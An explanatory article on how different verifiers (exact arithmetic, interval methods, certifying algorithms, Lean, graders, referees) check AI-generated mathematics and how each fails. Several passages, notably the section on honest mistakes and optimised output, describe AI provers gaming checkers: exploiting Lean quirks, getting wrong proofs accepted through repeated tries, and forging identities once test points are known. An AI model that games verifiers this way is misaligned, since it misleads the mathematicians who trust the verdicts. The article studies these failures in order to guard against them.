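# Checking AI-generated mathematics with different kinds of verifier: how each one fails and how to combine them

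## What does it mean to check an AI's mathematical claim?

A verifier is any procedure, human or mechanical, that takes a claim and the evidence for it and returns a verdict of accept, reject or inconclusive. A journal referee is a verifier, and so is a program that recomputes a sum. For most of the history of mathematics, a theorem gained acceptance as competent people worked through its proof and found nothing wrong.

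AI systems now write mathematics faster than people can read it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, on 372 problems, and a day later it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with help from the company's model Claude. He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a program can check every step, rather than as a paper. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages, more than any referee could read. The next day the Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops Lean, said that it had run the code through Lean's checker and had "full confidence" in the proof, according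 to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. How much confidence the check justifies depends on what the checker examined and what it could not examine.

### From the claim to the verdict

A check begins with a claim in ordinary mathematical language. A person or program encodes the claim in the form the checker needs, such as a formula for a solver or a theorem statement in Lean. The checker then examines an argument or computation given in support of the encoded claim, and somebody reads the output and draws a conclusion about the original claim. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, describes a process of this kind. A model found the solutions, humans worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. The Lean check and the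 humans who helped with the manuscripts were the only parts of the process independent of the model.

Errors can enter at every step. The claim in words may be wrong or lack a hypothesis that it needs. Besides the three withdrawals, OpenAI revised 14 other October manuscripts, and Retraction Watch lists corrected statements and clearer hypotheses among the repairs. The formal encoding may then differ from the claim. Rute (2025), in a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum, mentions that this can happen simply because the variables in front of the theorem are inconsistent. Contradictory assumptions imply every statement, so a theorem that follows them has a formally correct proof but no content.

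The argument may contain an error. A sign error in OpenAI's work invalidated the reasoning in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. Sometimes outsiders cannot examine the argument at all. OpenAI says its model has proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics. But according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

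The checker can be wrong too. The Lean Language Reference records a bug, since fixed, that a malicious program could use to get a proof of any statement accepted. Readers can also overestimate what a verdict establishes. Lean's editor shows a double blue tick beside a theorem once the checker has accepted its proof, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the tick appears even when a lemma the theorem relies on has only a placeholder for a proof.

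Very different things can do the checking:

- Exact arithmetic works with whole numbers, fractions and polynomials without any rounding, so that two expressions either agree exactly or do not.
- Interval methods compute with ranges in place of single numbers and round outwards, so that the true value stays inside the range.
- An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether any assignment of values makes a logical formula true, and a user who wants to prove a claim gives it the claim's negation and hopes that no assignment exists.
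- A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks a formal proof step by step against the rules of a logic.
- A language-model grader is an AI model that reads a proof in ordinary prose and returns a mark or a verdict.
- A human reviewer reads the same prose with knowledge of the field and a limited amount of time.

### What an acceptance may be an answer to

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give an example that fits on a few lines. Let

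p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1.

The claim is that p(x) ≥ 0 for every real number x ≥ −1, and it is true. The argument that comes with it runs as follows. The roots of p are −1, with multiplicity two, and 1, with multiplicity one. Hence p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and this is nonnegative because both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. But the multiplicities are the wrong way round, and the correct factorisation is p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). (The last step fails as well, since x − 1 is negative for every x below 1.)

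Suppose a verifier accepts this claim and its argument. The verdict is right if the verifier was checking whether the statement is true, but wrong if it was checking whether the argument is valid. The statement may also not be the one the author meant. For example, an author who wants to divide by p(x) needs p(x) > 0, which fails at x = −1 and x = 1, so even a flawless proof that p(x) ≥ 0 is not enough.

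Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, drew part of this distinction. A machine can check whether a file contains a derivation in a given formal system, but it cannot settle whether the theorem means what its author claims, because that requires comparing a formal statement with an informal claim. Pollack also pointed out that a person making this comparison has to read only the formal statement, the definitions it rests on, and any outstanding assumptions. If the checker is sound, nobody needs to read the intermediate lemmas. A proof of 17 million lines can therefore deserve belief before anyone has read all of it, provided that somebody has read those parts carefully.

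Pollack considered only the formal proof. AI laboratories now often release a paper with a Lean file, and even if Lean accepts the file, the paper's argument may not be valid, as Bastounis and colleagues found when they compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code.

A *false acceptance* occurs when the verifier accepts a claim or proof that is wrong, and a *false rejection* when it rejects one that is right. A verifier is *inconclusive* when it stops without a verdict, for example because it ran out of time or produced a bound that was too wide. Accepting the cubic with its bad factorisation is a false acceptance of the argument but a correct acceptance of the statement, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which one the verifier was judging.

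A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts anything wrong and *complete* if it accepts everything right. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that rejects every input is sound. Useful checkers give up some completeness to be sound. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) presents a checker for automatic rewrites of programs in the teaching language Scratch. It rejects any rewrite it cannot confirm is correct, so a rejection is weak evidence that the rewrite was wrong.

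### Untrusted search, trusted checking

Confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it, which lets a user rely on a result without relying on the program that found it. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) sets out the general scheme. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user cannot tell whether a bug has made y wrong. A certifying program also returns a *certificate* w, which is data that a small, simple program can use to confirm that y is right for that particular x.

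Their first example is deciding whether the points of a graph, some of which are joined by edges, can be coloured red or green so that every edge joins a red point to a green one. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring, and the checker confirms that the two ends of each edge have different colours. If the answer is no, the certificate is a closed cycle with an odd number of edges. Colours have to alternate around a cycle, so after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The checker confirms only that the edges are in the graph, that they form a closed cycle and that their number is odd. A user who sees why this cycle rules out a colouring does not need to know the theorem that every uncolourable graph contains one.

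If the checker rejects the certificate, the user discards the answer, even though the answer may be right and only the certificate wrong. A faulty search program can thus cause false rejections, but it cannot cause a false acceptance by itself. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), which reports a computer search for infinite algebraic counterexamples, says the same of its heuristics. They may miss a counterexample or produce a file that Lean rejects, but they cannot get a false theorem past Lean's *kernel*, the part of the proof assistant that makes the final check. The paper states this guarantee relative to the official encoding of the problem and the axioms that the rules permit.

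Producing a certificate can take a lot of computation. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) deals with the smallest number of comparisons that a fixed sorting circuit needs. Exhibiting a circuit easily certifies that a given number of comparisons is enough. A lower bound says that no smaller circuit exists, and the certificate for it here is a derivation in a purpose-built system of rules. Extracting this derivation from the final state of the search took significant additional processing, but a program much simpler than the search program, with a machine-checked proof of correctness, could then confirm the result.

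The *trusted base* is everything that must be correct for a checker's acceptance to establish the claim, including the checker's code, the compiler, the hardware, the axioms and the encoding of the claim. Rushby introduced the idea in computer security in 1981, according to *QED at Large* (2020). *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that code is called "trusted" because correctness depends on it, not because it is necessarily trustworthy.

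Designers of proof assistants try to keep the code that must be trusted small, a principle known as the de Bruijn criterion. HOL Light has a kernel of several hundred lines, according to *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019). In LEDA, a library of graph and geometry algorithms, one of the more complex algorithms has a checker that fits on a page, as *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) notes. The Scratch checker has a larger trusted part. Its system has 9,921 lines of deployed Python, and the guarantee does not depend on 5,352 of them, which leaves more than 4,500 to trust.

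A kernel's line count can also understate how much code must be trusted. *Metamath Zero* points out that when a kernel written in C++ shares a process with other code, certain errors anywhere in that code can corrupt the kernel. It avoids this by running the checker as a separate program.

This still leaves the question of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count that regress among three fatal weaknesses of automated proof, along with specification and utility. They repeat a thesis they first published with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem only after a community has read, criticised and absorbed it. In an earlier reply to the 1979 paper, Pollack accepted that belief in proofs rests on social mechanisms, but argued that those mechanisms can work on a formal proof through independent checking. He argued that people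 can read a short checker instead of a long proof, and rerun it with other compilers and on other machines. He thought it not credible that independent platforms would all wrongly agree, though he conceded that a bug in the checking program itself would be present on every machine.

Pollack's argument about the regress seems stronger than DeMillo and Lipton's, since his version ends with people reading something short enough to understand. But it doesn't answer their complaint about understanding, because nobody learns why the Riemann hypothesis should hold from a verdict on 17 million lines.

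### Honest mistakes and optimised output

The case for certificates assumes that a program's errors are unrelated to the checker's flaws. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) observes that a mistake goes unnoticed only if the program produces a wrong output and the checker also fails to spot the invalid certificate. With ordinary bugs this is unlikely, because a bug in a graph routine has no tendency to produce the particular invalid certificates that the checker wrongly accepts.

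Repeated attempts make it much more likely that a checker will accept a wrong proof. If a checker wrongly accepts one in a thousand wrong proofs, and a generator submits a thousand of them, each with the same independent chance, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A system that learns from the verdicts can get wrong proofs accepted more often than blind repetition would, since each acceptance shows it what passes. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI models with a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. He also says that weak mathematicians used to write weak papers, with the emphasis in the wrong places, and that AI has made that sign unreliable for people who read proofs in prose.

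In *Validating a Lean Proof*, the Lean developers call an attempt honest if it aims to create a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if it goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit the system. They class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This need not imply that a model intends to deceive, because selecting for proofs that get accepted can turn up the same tricks a cheat would look for. In December 2025, Rute described AI exploitation of Lean's quirks as rare so far, but this was one expert's impression on a forum, and he expected that it could come up more often.

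An AI optimised to get a proof accepted can succeed without exploiting a bug in the checker, even when the written proof it started from is wrong. Bastounis and colleagues describe the usual loop for turning a written proof into Lean. The AI receives the written argument and a faithful Lean version of the theorem, drafts a Lean proof guided by the argument, and revises it until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one, so when the written argument is wrong, the loop rewards the AI for finding a different one. In the cubic example the AI has to do this, because no valid Lean proof can establish the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)².

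## What can exact arithmetic prove, and how does it go wrong?

Substituting x = 0 is enough to prove the factorisation false. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 equals 1 there, while (x − 1)(x + 1)² equals −1, so they are different polynomials. This check uses only whole-number arithmetic, and anyone can repeat it.

Most scientific software uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number to a fixed length, usually 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal ones), and rounds after every operation. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, so the machine stores a nearby number, and in most programming languages the test 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 comes out false. Exact arithmetic stores whole numbers in full, however long they are, and stores a fraction as a pair of whole numbers. It can also handle an irrational number if it is *algebraic*, meaning a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients.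 For √2, the program stores the polynomial x² − 2 and an interval, such as [1, 2], that contains √2 but not the other root. Sums and products of algebraic numbers are also algebraic, and a program can always decide whether two of them are equal.

Exact arithmetic can settle any claim that comes down to finitely many exact comparisons. It can confirm a polynomial identity, go through every case of a finite problem, or check that an explicit construction has its claimed properties. One failed evaluation refutes a universal claim, but successful evaluations do not generally prove one. For example, Euler's expression n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it equals 41².

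### When a few points are enough

Four evaluations do prove the correct factorisation. Both p(x) and (x − 1)²(x + 1) equal 0 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0, 0 at x = 1 and 3 at x = 2. Their difference has degree at most 3, so it has at most three roots unless it is zero everywhere. It is zero at four points, so it is zero everywhere. The original claim then follows by hand, since (x − 1)² is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative when x ≥ −1.

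Agreement at four points proves agreement at all points because of the theorem about roots, and there is no such theorem for Euler's primes. The number of points also matters. The false factorisation agrees with p at both −1 and 1, so someone who tested it only at those roots would accept it.

With many variables this method needs too many points. A polynomial of degree 3 in each of 20 variables needs a grid of 4²⁰ points, about a trillion. Random testing is far cheaper, and the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds its error. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d, and draw each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of numbers. Then

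P(f = 0 at the chosen point) ≤ d / |S|.

A verifier can test whether two polynomials are equal by applying this to their difference. For the false factorisation, if x is drawn from the whole numbers 1 to 1,000, the chance of missing the error is at most 3/1000. (The actual chance is 1/1000, because the difference is 2(1 − x²), which is zero only at x = 1 in this range.) Ten independent draws bring the bound below 10⁻²⁵. The test never rejects a true identity, and its rate of false acceptance is small and known.

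The bound holds only if the identity is fixed before the verifier draws the points. A generator that had access to the points a₁, …, aₖ in advance could add a nonzero multiple of (x − a₁)…(x − aₖ) to one side of a true identity, and the resulting false identity would pass because the added term vanishes at every point. The verifier also needs a reliable limit on the degree and must evaluate both sides exactly, since rounding can hide a small difference or create one.

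### Turning a floating-point answer into a proof

Search programs mostly use floating point because it is fast. A certifier can then convert the answer they find into exact numbers and check those.

*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) did this for the exponent ω, which measures how the number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. The schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and the best previous result was ω < 2.371339. Earlier researchers had set up an optimisation problem and proved that any feasible solution with value Ω implies ω ≤ Ω. It is therefore enough to show that the solution satisfies the constraints, even if it isn't the best one. The new search adjusted nearly 7 million parameters and reached a value of 2.371177.

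With the settings the team used, the central constraint has the form

E + M·Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where E and M depend on the parameters, largely through entropies of probability distributions. A floating-point solution satisfies this only up to rounding error, and its probabilities may not even add up to exactly 1. So the team rounded the solution to rational numbers and computed everything that follows from it exactly. Logarithms of rationals are mostly irrational, so the team replaced each logarithm by a rational bound on the safe side. To see how such a bound works, note that 7⁶ = 117,649 is less than 2¹⁷ = 131,072, and hence log₂ 7 < 17/6. Putting 17/6 on the right-hand side makes the constraint harder to satisfy, and parameters that pass the harder test also pass the real one. The actual proof needs much tighter fractions, because the whole improvement is only 0.000162.

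One quantity in E needed more care because no formula gives its value. It is the largest entropy that any distribution with given marginals (the distributions of its separate coordinates) can have. It enters E with a minus sign, so an overestimate is safe. The certificate consists of a distribution y with the right marginals and a list of numbers showing that log y is, to within ε, a constant plus one term for each coordinate. Entropy is concave, so it never exceeds its tangent at y, and that tangent rises by at most 2ε between y and any other distribution with the same marginals. Adding 2ε to the entropy of y therefore gives a valid upper bound, however the program found y.

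The result still depends on the earlier theorem, on a correct transcription of a constraint whose nested definitions run to several pages, and on the verification code. Dupont and colleagues were still preparing that code for release when they published. Until they release it, outsiders can follow the reasoning but cannot rerun the arithmetic.

*NeuralCert* (Roeling, September 2026) gives an unusually open account of what goes wrong between the floating-point answer and the exact one. A neural network proposes a function, and separate programs certify what the function achieves. One of the mathematical problems concerns a constant Mₖ that number theorists use to bound the gaps between primes. Mₖ is the supremum of a ratio of integrals over a class of functions of k variables, so the ratio for any explicit function in the class is a lower bound for Mₖ. The certifier approximates the network's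 function by polynomials with rational coefficients, for which the ratio is a rational number.

The whole numbers in this ratio are enormous, so the certifier computes only their remainders modulo many primes, then reconstructs the numbers with the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, an integer that leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 and remainder 4 on division by 7 leaves remainder 32 on division by 35. If it is known to lie between −17 and 17, it must be −3. If that bound were wrong and the integer were 32, the calculation would still return −3 without warning. The result is therefore guaranteed only if the bound on the integer's size is correct. Roeling derives a bound in advance and adds primes until their product exceeds four times that bound.

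Roeling's development log covers 14 versions of the certifier. In all but one of the defects, the floating-point and exact calculations gave different results without warning, and none of them showed at small k. In one run with k = 500, the floating-point value was about 4.19, but after 11 hours the exact program certified 0.000089. The code had rounded all the weights in the function to the same absolute precision, which wiped out weights that were tiny but essential. At k = 53, the floating-point value was 3.994 and the exact value was 3.594, because the certifier had applied weights for rescaled functions to the unscaled ones. Roeling corrected this, found the same mistake in a second part of the code, and then certified 3.9944.

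The low values were still true lower bounds, since any explicit choice of weights gives one. But the damaged weights made the bounds weak, so good functions nearly went unused.

An early run at k = 3600 went wrong in the other direction. The floating-point program reported 8.1376, and a value above 8 would have given a result about three primes close together. The number looked credible because it stayed stable on finer grids and lay below a proven ceiling of about 8.19. But the exact stage could not reproduce it from the exported function. The program had left out a scale factor. The resulting error depended on how narrow a function was, and the optimiser had put nearly all its weight on the function with the largest error. Without the exact stage, the number would probably have passed as a discovery. Roeling later reached the threshold with a different, explicit function, using interval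 methods to certify M₃₆₅₅ ≥ 8.000064869.

Another of Roeling's certificates, which resembles the cubic example, has to show that a polynomial of degree 38 is nonnegative from some point onwards. The certifier splits the polynomial into squared factors and a remaining factor R, just as p splits into (x − 1)² and x + 1. The sign of x + 1 is easy to see, but R is too complicated to judge by inspection. The certifier therefore checks that R is positive at the starting point and then builds a Sturm chain, a sequence of polynomials obtained from R and its derivative by repeated division. From one point to a later one, the number of sign changes along the chain drops by exactly the number of distinct roots of R between them. Here the number is the same at the starting point and at infinity, so R has no root in between and stays positive, which proves that the original polynomial is nonnegative from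 the starting point onwards.

Roeling cautions that a function that fails certification may still be good, and that a certified function need not be the best. The certificates are not machine-checked proofs, and Roeling regards a version in Lean or Coq (now called Rocq) as a strictly stronger guarantee.

### A counterexample about infinitely many steps

A counterexample is usually the easiest thing to check exactly, but some claims concern what happens in the long run. AdaBoost is a learning algorithm that repeatedly picks the best of several crude classification rules and then gives more weight to the examples it gets wrong. In 2012 three researchers asked whether the weights always converge to a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample with 2,500 examples and eight rules. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the original version, which needed 10³⁰ examples,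 in a long exchange guided by people and by critiques from a second model. Later conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reduced the number of examples. Running the algorithm could not prove that the counterexample works, because weights that look irregular after a million steps may still converge later.

The construction splits updates between two small learning problems. Updates come in bursts of five, and each burst goes to whichever problem is further from a common orbit. A burst multiplies that distance by a factor close to 0.3074 for problem A and 0.4515 for problem B. If the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors is irrational, A receives an irrational share of the bursts, about 0.4026, and no repeating pattern can produce an irrational share.

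Exact algebra can prove that a number is irrational, which no amount of computed decimal digits can do. Call the two limiting factors a and b. Both are algebraic, so each has a *norm*, the product of all the roots of the simplest polynomial with rational coefficients that it satisfies. The norm of a is 1/2 and that of b is 1. If the ratio of their logarithms were rational, some positive power of a would equal a positive power of b. Taking norms of both sides in a common number field would make a positive power of 1/2 equal to 1, which is impossible.

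A program checks sixteen finite statements in exact arithmetic, and the paper proves the rest by ordinary mathematical argument. One of the sixteen covers the first 140 updates from an explicit starting point. At each update, the program compares the eight rules and their negations and confirms that the chosen one is strictly the best. After these 140 updates, the weights are close enough to the orbit for the general argument to apply.

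Wang wrote the main program with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and checked the main inequalities again in SageMath, an open-source mathematics system. The two programs share some code and follow the same mathematical specification, so, as Wang points out, a mistake in the specification would affect both. The paper therefore lists each of the sixteen statements beside the lemma that uses it, so that readers can compare the two. Reviewing the argument and the certificate took longer than producing them with the models.

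### Exact answers to the wrong question

Exact arithmetic does not protect against a wrong encoding. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) reports that a sign error in the description of an exponential factor corrupted two days of output. The researchers spotted it only because the discrepancy was exactly twice a term they already knew. They first try every new tool on a solved problem and require exact agreement. This practice also caught a library routine that failed on its own documented examples.

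The researchers ran into a subtler problem when a search found no solution. Either the family of formulas was too small or they had set up the problem wrongly, and the failed search didn't show which. They wasted considerable effort enlarging a family that could never have contained the answer. They then made the solver count the candidates before comparing them with the data. If there are none, the family is too small, and if there are some but none fits, the problem is set up wrongly.

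### Bugs in the library

Even when a problem is encoded correctly, the software can compute the wrong answer. In *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, Durán, Pérez and Varona (2014) describe looking for counterexamples to their own conjectures by computing determinants of integer matrices. They had chosen integers to avoid rounding. One of them found counterexamples using Mathematica, but another checked these in Maple, a different system, and found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then also produced "counterexamples" to a theorem from 1961, and sometimes gave different answers for the same input.

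The three eventually isolated the fault in random 14 × 14 matrices with very large entries. For one matrix, two runs gave determinants of about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. The true value is about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude.

They reported the bug in October 2013. Lichtblau (2014), who works on Mathematica at Wolfram Research, described what followed in a thread on the company's forum about the article, stressing that this was his own view. He wrote that the developers traced the original example to a typing error and corrected it in version 10.0.0. That error had masked a deeper fault, which they learned about only in August 2014 and repaired in version 10.0.2. Older versions had used a slower method without this problem. Another user in the thread got a consistent value for one bad matrix by inverting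 it and taking the reciprocal of the inverse's determinant. A third user confirmed that value with a separate program that reduced the matrix by rows and columns.

Open code lets outsiders trace such bugs but does not prevent them. *Beyond the black box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes a determinant bug in SageMath, although SageMath had computed the trio's determinant correctly. One release ran forever on matrices of sizes 51 to 63. To find an integer determinant, the program computed determinants modulo large primes, and to compute those it called the integer determinant routine again. A developer had caused the loop by changing the definition of a "large" prime in another part of the code. This bug produced no answer rather than a wrong one, which made it much easier to notice.

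The repair took two days and came with new tests. SageMath must now compute determinants of random integer matrices up to size 80 × 80 and confirm that det(A²) = det(A)² for a random matrix A. The second test is easy to run because it needs no known answer, but it is incomplete, since a routine that returned 1 for every matrix would pass.

### Rules with exceptions, and the problem of zero

Computer algebra systems also make mistakes when they work with symbols instead of numbers. Many simplifications hold for almost all values but fail at a few. For example, p(x)/(x − 1)² simplifies to x + 1 except at x = 1, where the quotient is undefined, and a system that cancels the factor may not record the exception. Durán and colleagues give an example from quantum mechanics in which Mathematica returned 0 for an expression in r and s, but √(2/15) when they set r = s = 1. They also asked for the integral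 of e^(−pt) sinh³ t from 0 to infinity. For real p, this integral converges only when p > 3, because sinh³ t grows like e^(3t)/8 for large t. Mathematica gave a formula with the condition 0 < p < 1, under which the integral is infinite.

Lichtblau attributed that condition to a simple coding error. Another of the trio's examples was harder to fix. Mathematica had returned a complex number for the integral of a positive real function because it had missed a singularity. The developers changed the program to leave this integral unevaluated, but it then also stopped evaluating closely related integrals that it had been computing correctly. The change again traded completeness for soundness, and Lichtblau was unsure whether it would survive testing.

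Many of these errors involve whether an expression equals zero, which a program must determine before it divides by the expression or cancels it. For polynomials with rational coefficients, expanding and collecting terms gives the answer. But Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no algorithm can always decide whether an expression in x is zero everywhere if the expression may contain rational numbers, π, log 2, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Numerical evidence can mislead. The number e^(π√163) is within 10⁻¹² of the integer 262,537,412,640,768,744 but not equal to it, and a program working to 25 significant digits could not distinguish the two.

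Strict inequalities are easier, because you can tell which of two different numbers is larger by computing enough digits. The matrix multiplication result only needs its constraint to hold with a small margin, so rational bounds on logarithms were enough.

### The cost of exactness

Numbers can grow quickly in exact arithmetic. Squaring a fraction roughly doubles its number of digits, so a program that started with one digit and squared 140 times would need about 10⁴² digits. Working modulo primes limits the size of intermediate numbers, but a large answer needs many primes, and one of Roeling's calculations needed about 28,000. The certifier's work also grows with the square of the number of component functions, so before the exact stage, Roeling removes components that contribute little. Removing them can weaken the bound but cannot make it false.

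Low-precision arithmetic in the search can also weaken the result, even when the final check is exact. In one of Roeling's experiments at k = 50, a high-precision search certified a bound of 3.6347. The same search in ordinary floating point discarded more than half of the available directions as numerically unreliable, and the bound fell to 3.3696. Both bounds are correct, but an exact check afterwards can't recover the directions the search discarded.

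## What do interval methods guarantee, and when do they fail?

A program can rarely write down the exact value of a sine, an integral or a solution of a differential equation, but interval methods can compute a range that contains it. To prove that such a quantity exceeds 8, as Roeling did for M₃₆₅₅, one only needs a range whose lower end is above 8.

The basic operations on intervals are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],

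[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)].

Dividing by [c, d] means multiplying by [1/d, 1/c], which is defined only if [c, d] does not contain 0. If x lies in the first interval and y in the second, then the sum, difference, product or quotient of x and y lies in the computed interval. This is the *inclusion property*. A computer cannot store most endpoints exactly, so the program rounds each lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up. This *outward rounding* can only enlarge an interval, so the inclusion property still holds. A long formula is a chain of these operations, each applied to intervals that contain the true intermediate values, so the final result is an *enclosure*, an interval guaranteed to contain the true value.

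The input can also be a whole interval X. The enclosure then contains f(x) for every x in X, so if its lower end is positive, f is positive at all of these infinitely many points.

### Why a true inequality can stay undecided

Take the interval [0.9, 1.1] around the double root of p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. There x³ lies in [0.729, 1.331] and x² in [0.81, 1.21]. Evaluating p term by term gives

[0.729 − 1.21 − 1.1 + 1, 1.331 − 0.81 − 0.9 + 1] = [−0.581, 0.621].

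This enclosure is correct, but it contains both positive and negative values, so it doesn't determine the sign of p. The factorised form (x − 1)²(x + 1) gives [0, 0.01] × [1.9, 2.1] = [0, 0.021], which proves that p ≥ 0 on the whole interval.

Reaching −0.581 would require x to be 0.9 in the first term and 1.1 in the next two. The calculation allows this because it treats x as a separate variable in each term, which is known as the *dependency problem*. The simplest example is subtracting the interval [0.9, 1.1] from itself, which gives [−0.2, 0.2] instead of 0. Squaring has to be a separate operation because even in the good form, computing the square as (x − 1) × (x − 1) gives [−0.01, 0.01] and a final lower bound of −0.021.

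Cutting the interval into smaller pieces, the usual remedy, does not help at the double root. On [1 − h, 1 + h], the term-by-term lower bound is −6h + 2h² − h³, which is negative for every positive h, so the piece containing 1 always stays undecided. The pieces near it must be very small. At a small distance d from the root, p is about 2d², but the computed lower bound on a piece of half-width h can be about 6h too low, so h must be below d²/3. Proving the inequality to within 0.001 of the root takes about 1,500 pieces on each side.

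*Taylor models* reduce the problem by keeping part of the formula symbolic, as *A library of Taylor models for PVS automatic proof checker* explains. Suppose x = 1 + 0.1e, where e lies in [−1, 1]. The first-order parts of x³, −x² and −x are 0.3e, −0.2e and −0.1e, which cancel. Only the higher-order remainders need intervals, so the enclosure shrinks to [−0.011, 0.031]. This is nearly 30 times narrower than before, but the lower bound is still negative.

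This happens even with careful evaluation if the calculation allows any error in the coefficients, because the enclosure then also covers polynomials such as p − 10⁻³⁰, which is negative at 1. Interval methods can prove inequalities that hold with some margin, but when the two sides are equal at some point, the proof also needs exact information.

That information is available for the cubic. Whole-number arithmetic shows that p and its derivative are both 0 at x = 1. The second derivative, 6x − 2, lies in [3.4, 4.6] on [0.9, 1.1], so the minimum of p on that interval is 0. Near the other root, p(−1) = 0 and the derivative is at least 3.23 on [−1, −0.9], so p is nonnegative there too. Term-by-term evaluation on fewer than a hundred pieces shows that p is nonnegative on [−0.9, 0.9] and [1.1, 2]. For the remaining range, x ≥ 2, we can write p(x) = x³(1 − t − t² + t³), where t = 1/x lies in [0,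 0.5]. A single evaluation shows that the bracket is at least 0.25, so p is positive there.

### Balls, and proofs that a root exists

Many programs store an interval as a midpoint and a radius, written [m ± r] and called a ball. *Arb* (Johansson, 2016) presents a widely used library of this type. The midpoint can have thousands of digits, but the radius needs only a few, so tracking the error takes little extra computation. To add two balls, the program rounds the sum of the midpoints to the working precision. The new radius must be at least the sum of the old radii plus the rounding error. With three-digit midpoints, for example, the midpoint of [9.87 ± 0.01] + [1.46 ± 0.01] is 11.33, which rounds to 11.3, and the radius becomes 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.05.

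An enclosure may be too wide to be useful. *Computing hypergeometric functions rigorously* (2016) gives the example π ∈ [0 ± 10¹²³], which it calls "correct but useless". If rounding caused the width, computing with more digits will narrow the enclosure. *Nemo/Hecke* (2017), which describes algebra packages built partly on Arb, recommends trying a precision p and starting again with 2p if the computation fails. Comparing e^(π√163) with its neighbouring integer is inconclusive at 25 digits, but 40 digits separate the two. If they had been equal, the program would have kept doubling the precision forever. More precision doesn't help with the dependency problem either, because the result [−0.581, 0.621] contained no rounding error.

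Enclosures can also prove that an equation has a solution, which a small numerical error cannot. Let f be a function with a continuous derivative on an interval X, let m be a point in X, and let f′(X) be an enclosure of the slope of f over X that does not contain 0. The interval Newton test computes

N(X) = m − f(m)/f′(X).

If N(X) lies inside X, then f has exactly one root in X. Every straight line through (m, f(m)) with a slope in f′(X) reaches zero inside X. The graph of f stays between the steepest and the shallowest of these lines, so it must also reach zero inside X. It can't do so twice, because its slope never changes sign.

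For the cubic, let X = [−1.1, −0.95] and m = −1.025. Then p(m) is about −0.1025 and the slope lies in [3.6075, 4.83], so N(X) is about [−1.0038, −0.9965]. Because N(X) lies inside X, this proves that X contains a root, without using the factorisation. On [0.9, 1.1] the test fails because the slope is 0 at the double root, so its enclosure, [−0.77, 0.83], contains 0.

For systems of equations, the Krawczyk test avoids dividing by an interval. It uses

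K(X) = m − Y·f(m) + (I − Y·f′(X))(X − m),

where X is now a box, f′(X) encloses the matrix of partial derivatives, I is the identity matrix and Y is an approximate inverse of the derivative matrix at m. If K(X) lies in the interior of X, the box contains exactly one solution. An ordinary floating-point program can supply both m and Y, since a bad choice only makes the test fail.

### The Lorenz attractor

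Warwick Tucker used interval methods to prove a conjecture about chaos. Edward Lorenz had found chaotic behaviour in weather simulations, and in 1963 he conjectured that a simplified model with three differential equations has a *strange attractor*, a set that solutions settle onto while nearby solutions keep moving apart. Stephen Smale later put a rigorous proof on his list of problems for the next century. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) recounts how Tucker solved the problem with a careful version of Euler's method in interval arithmetic.

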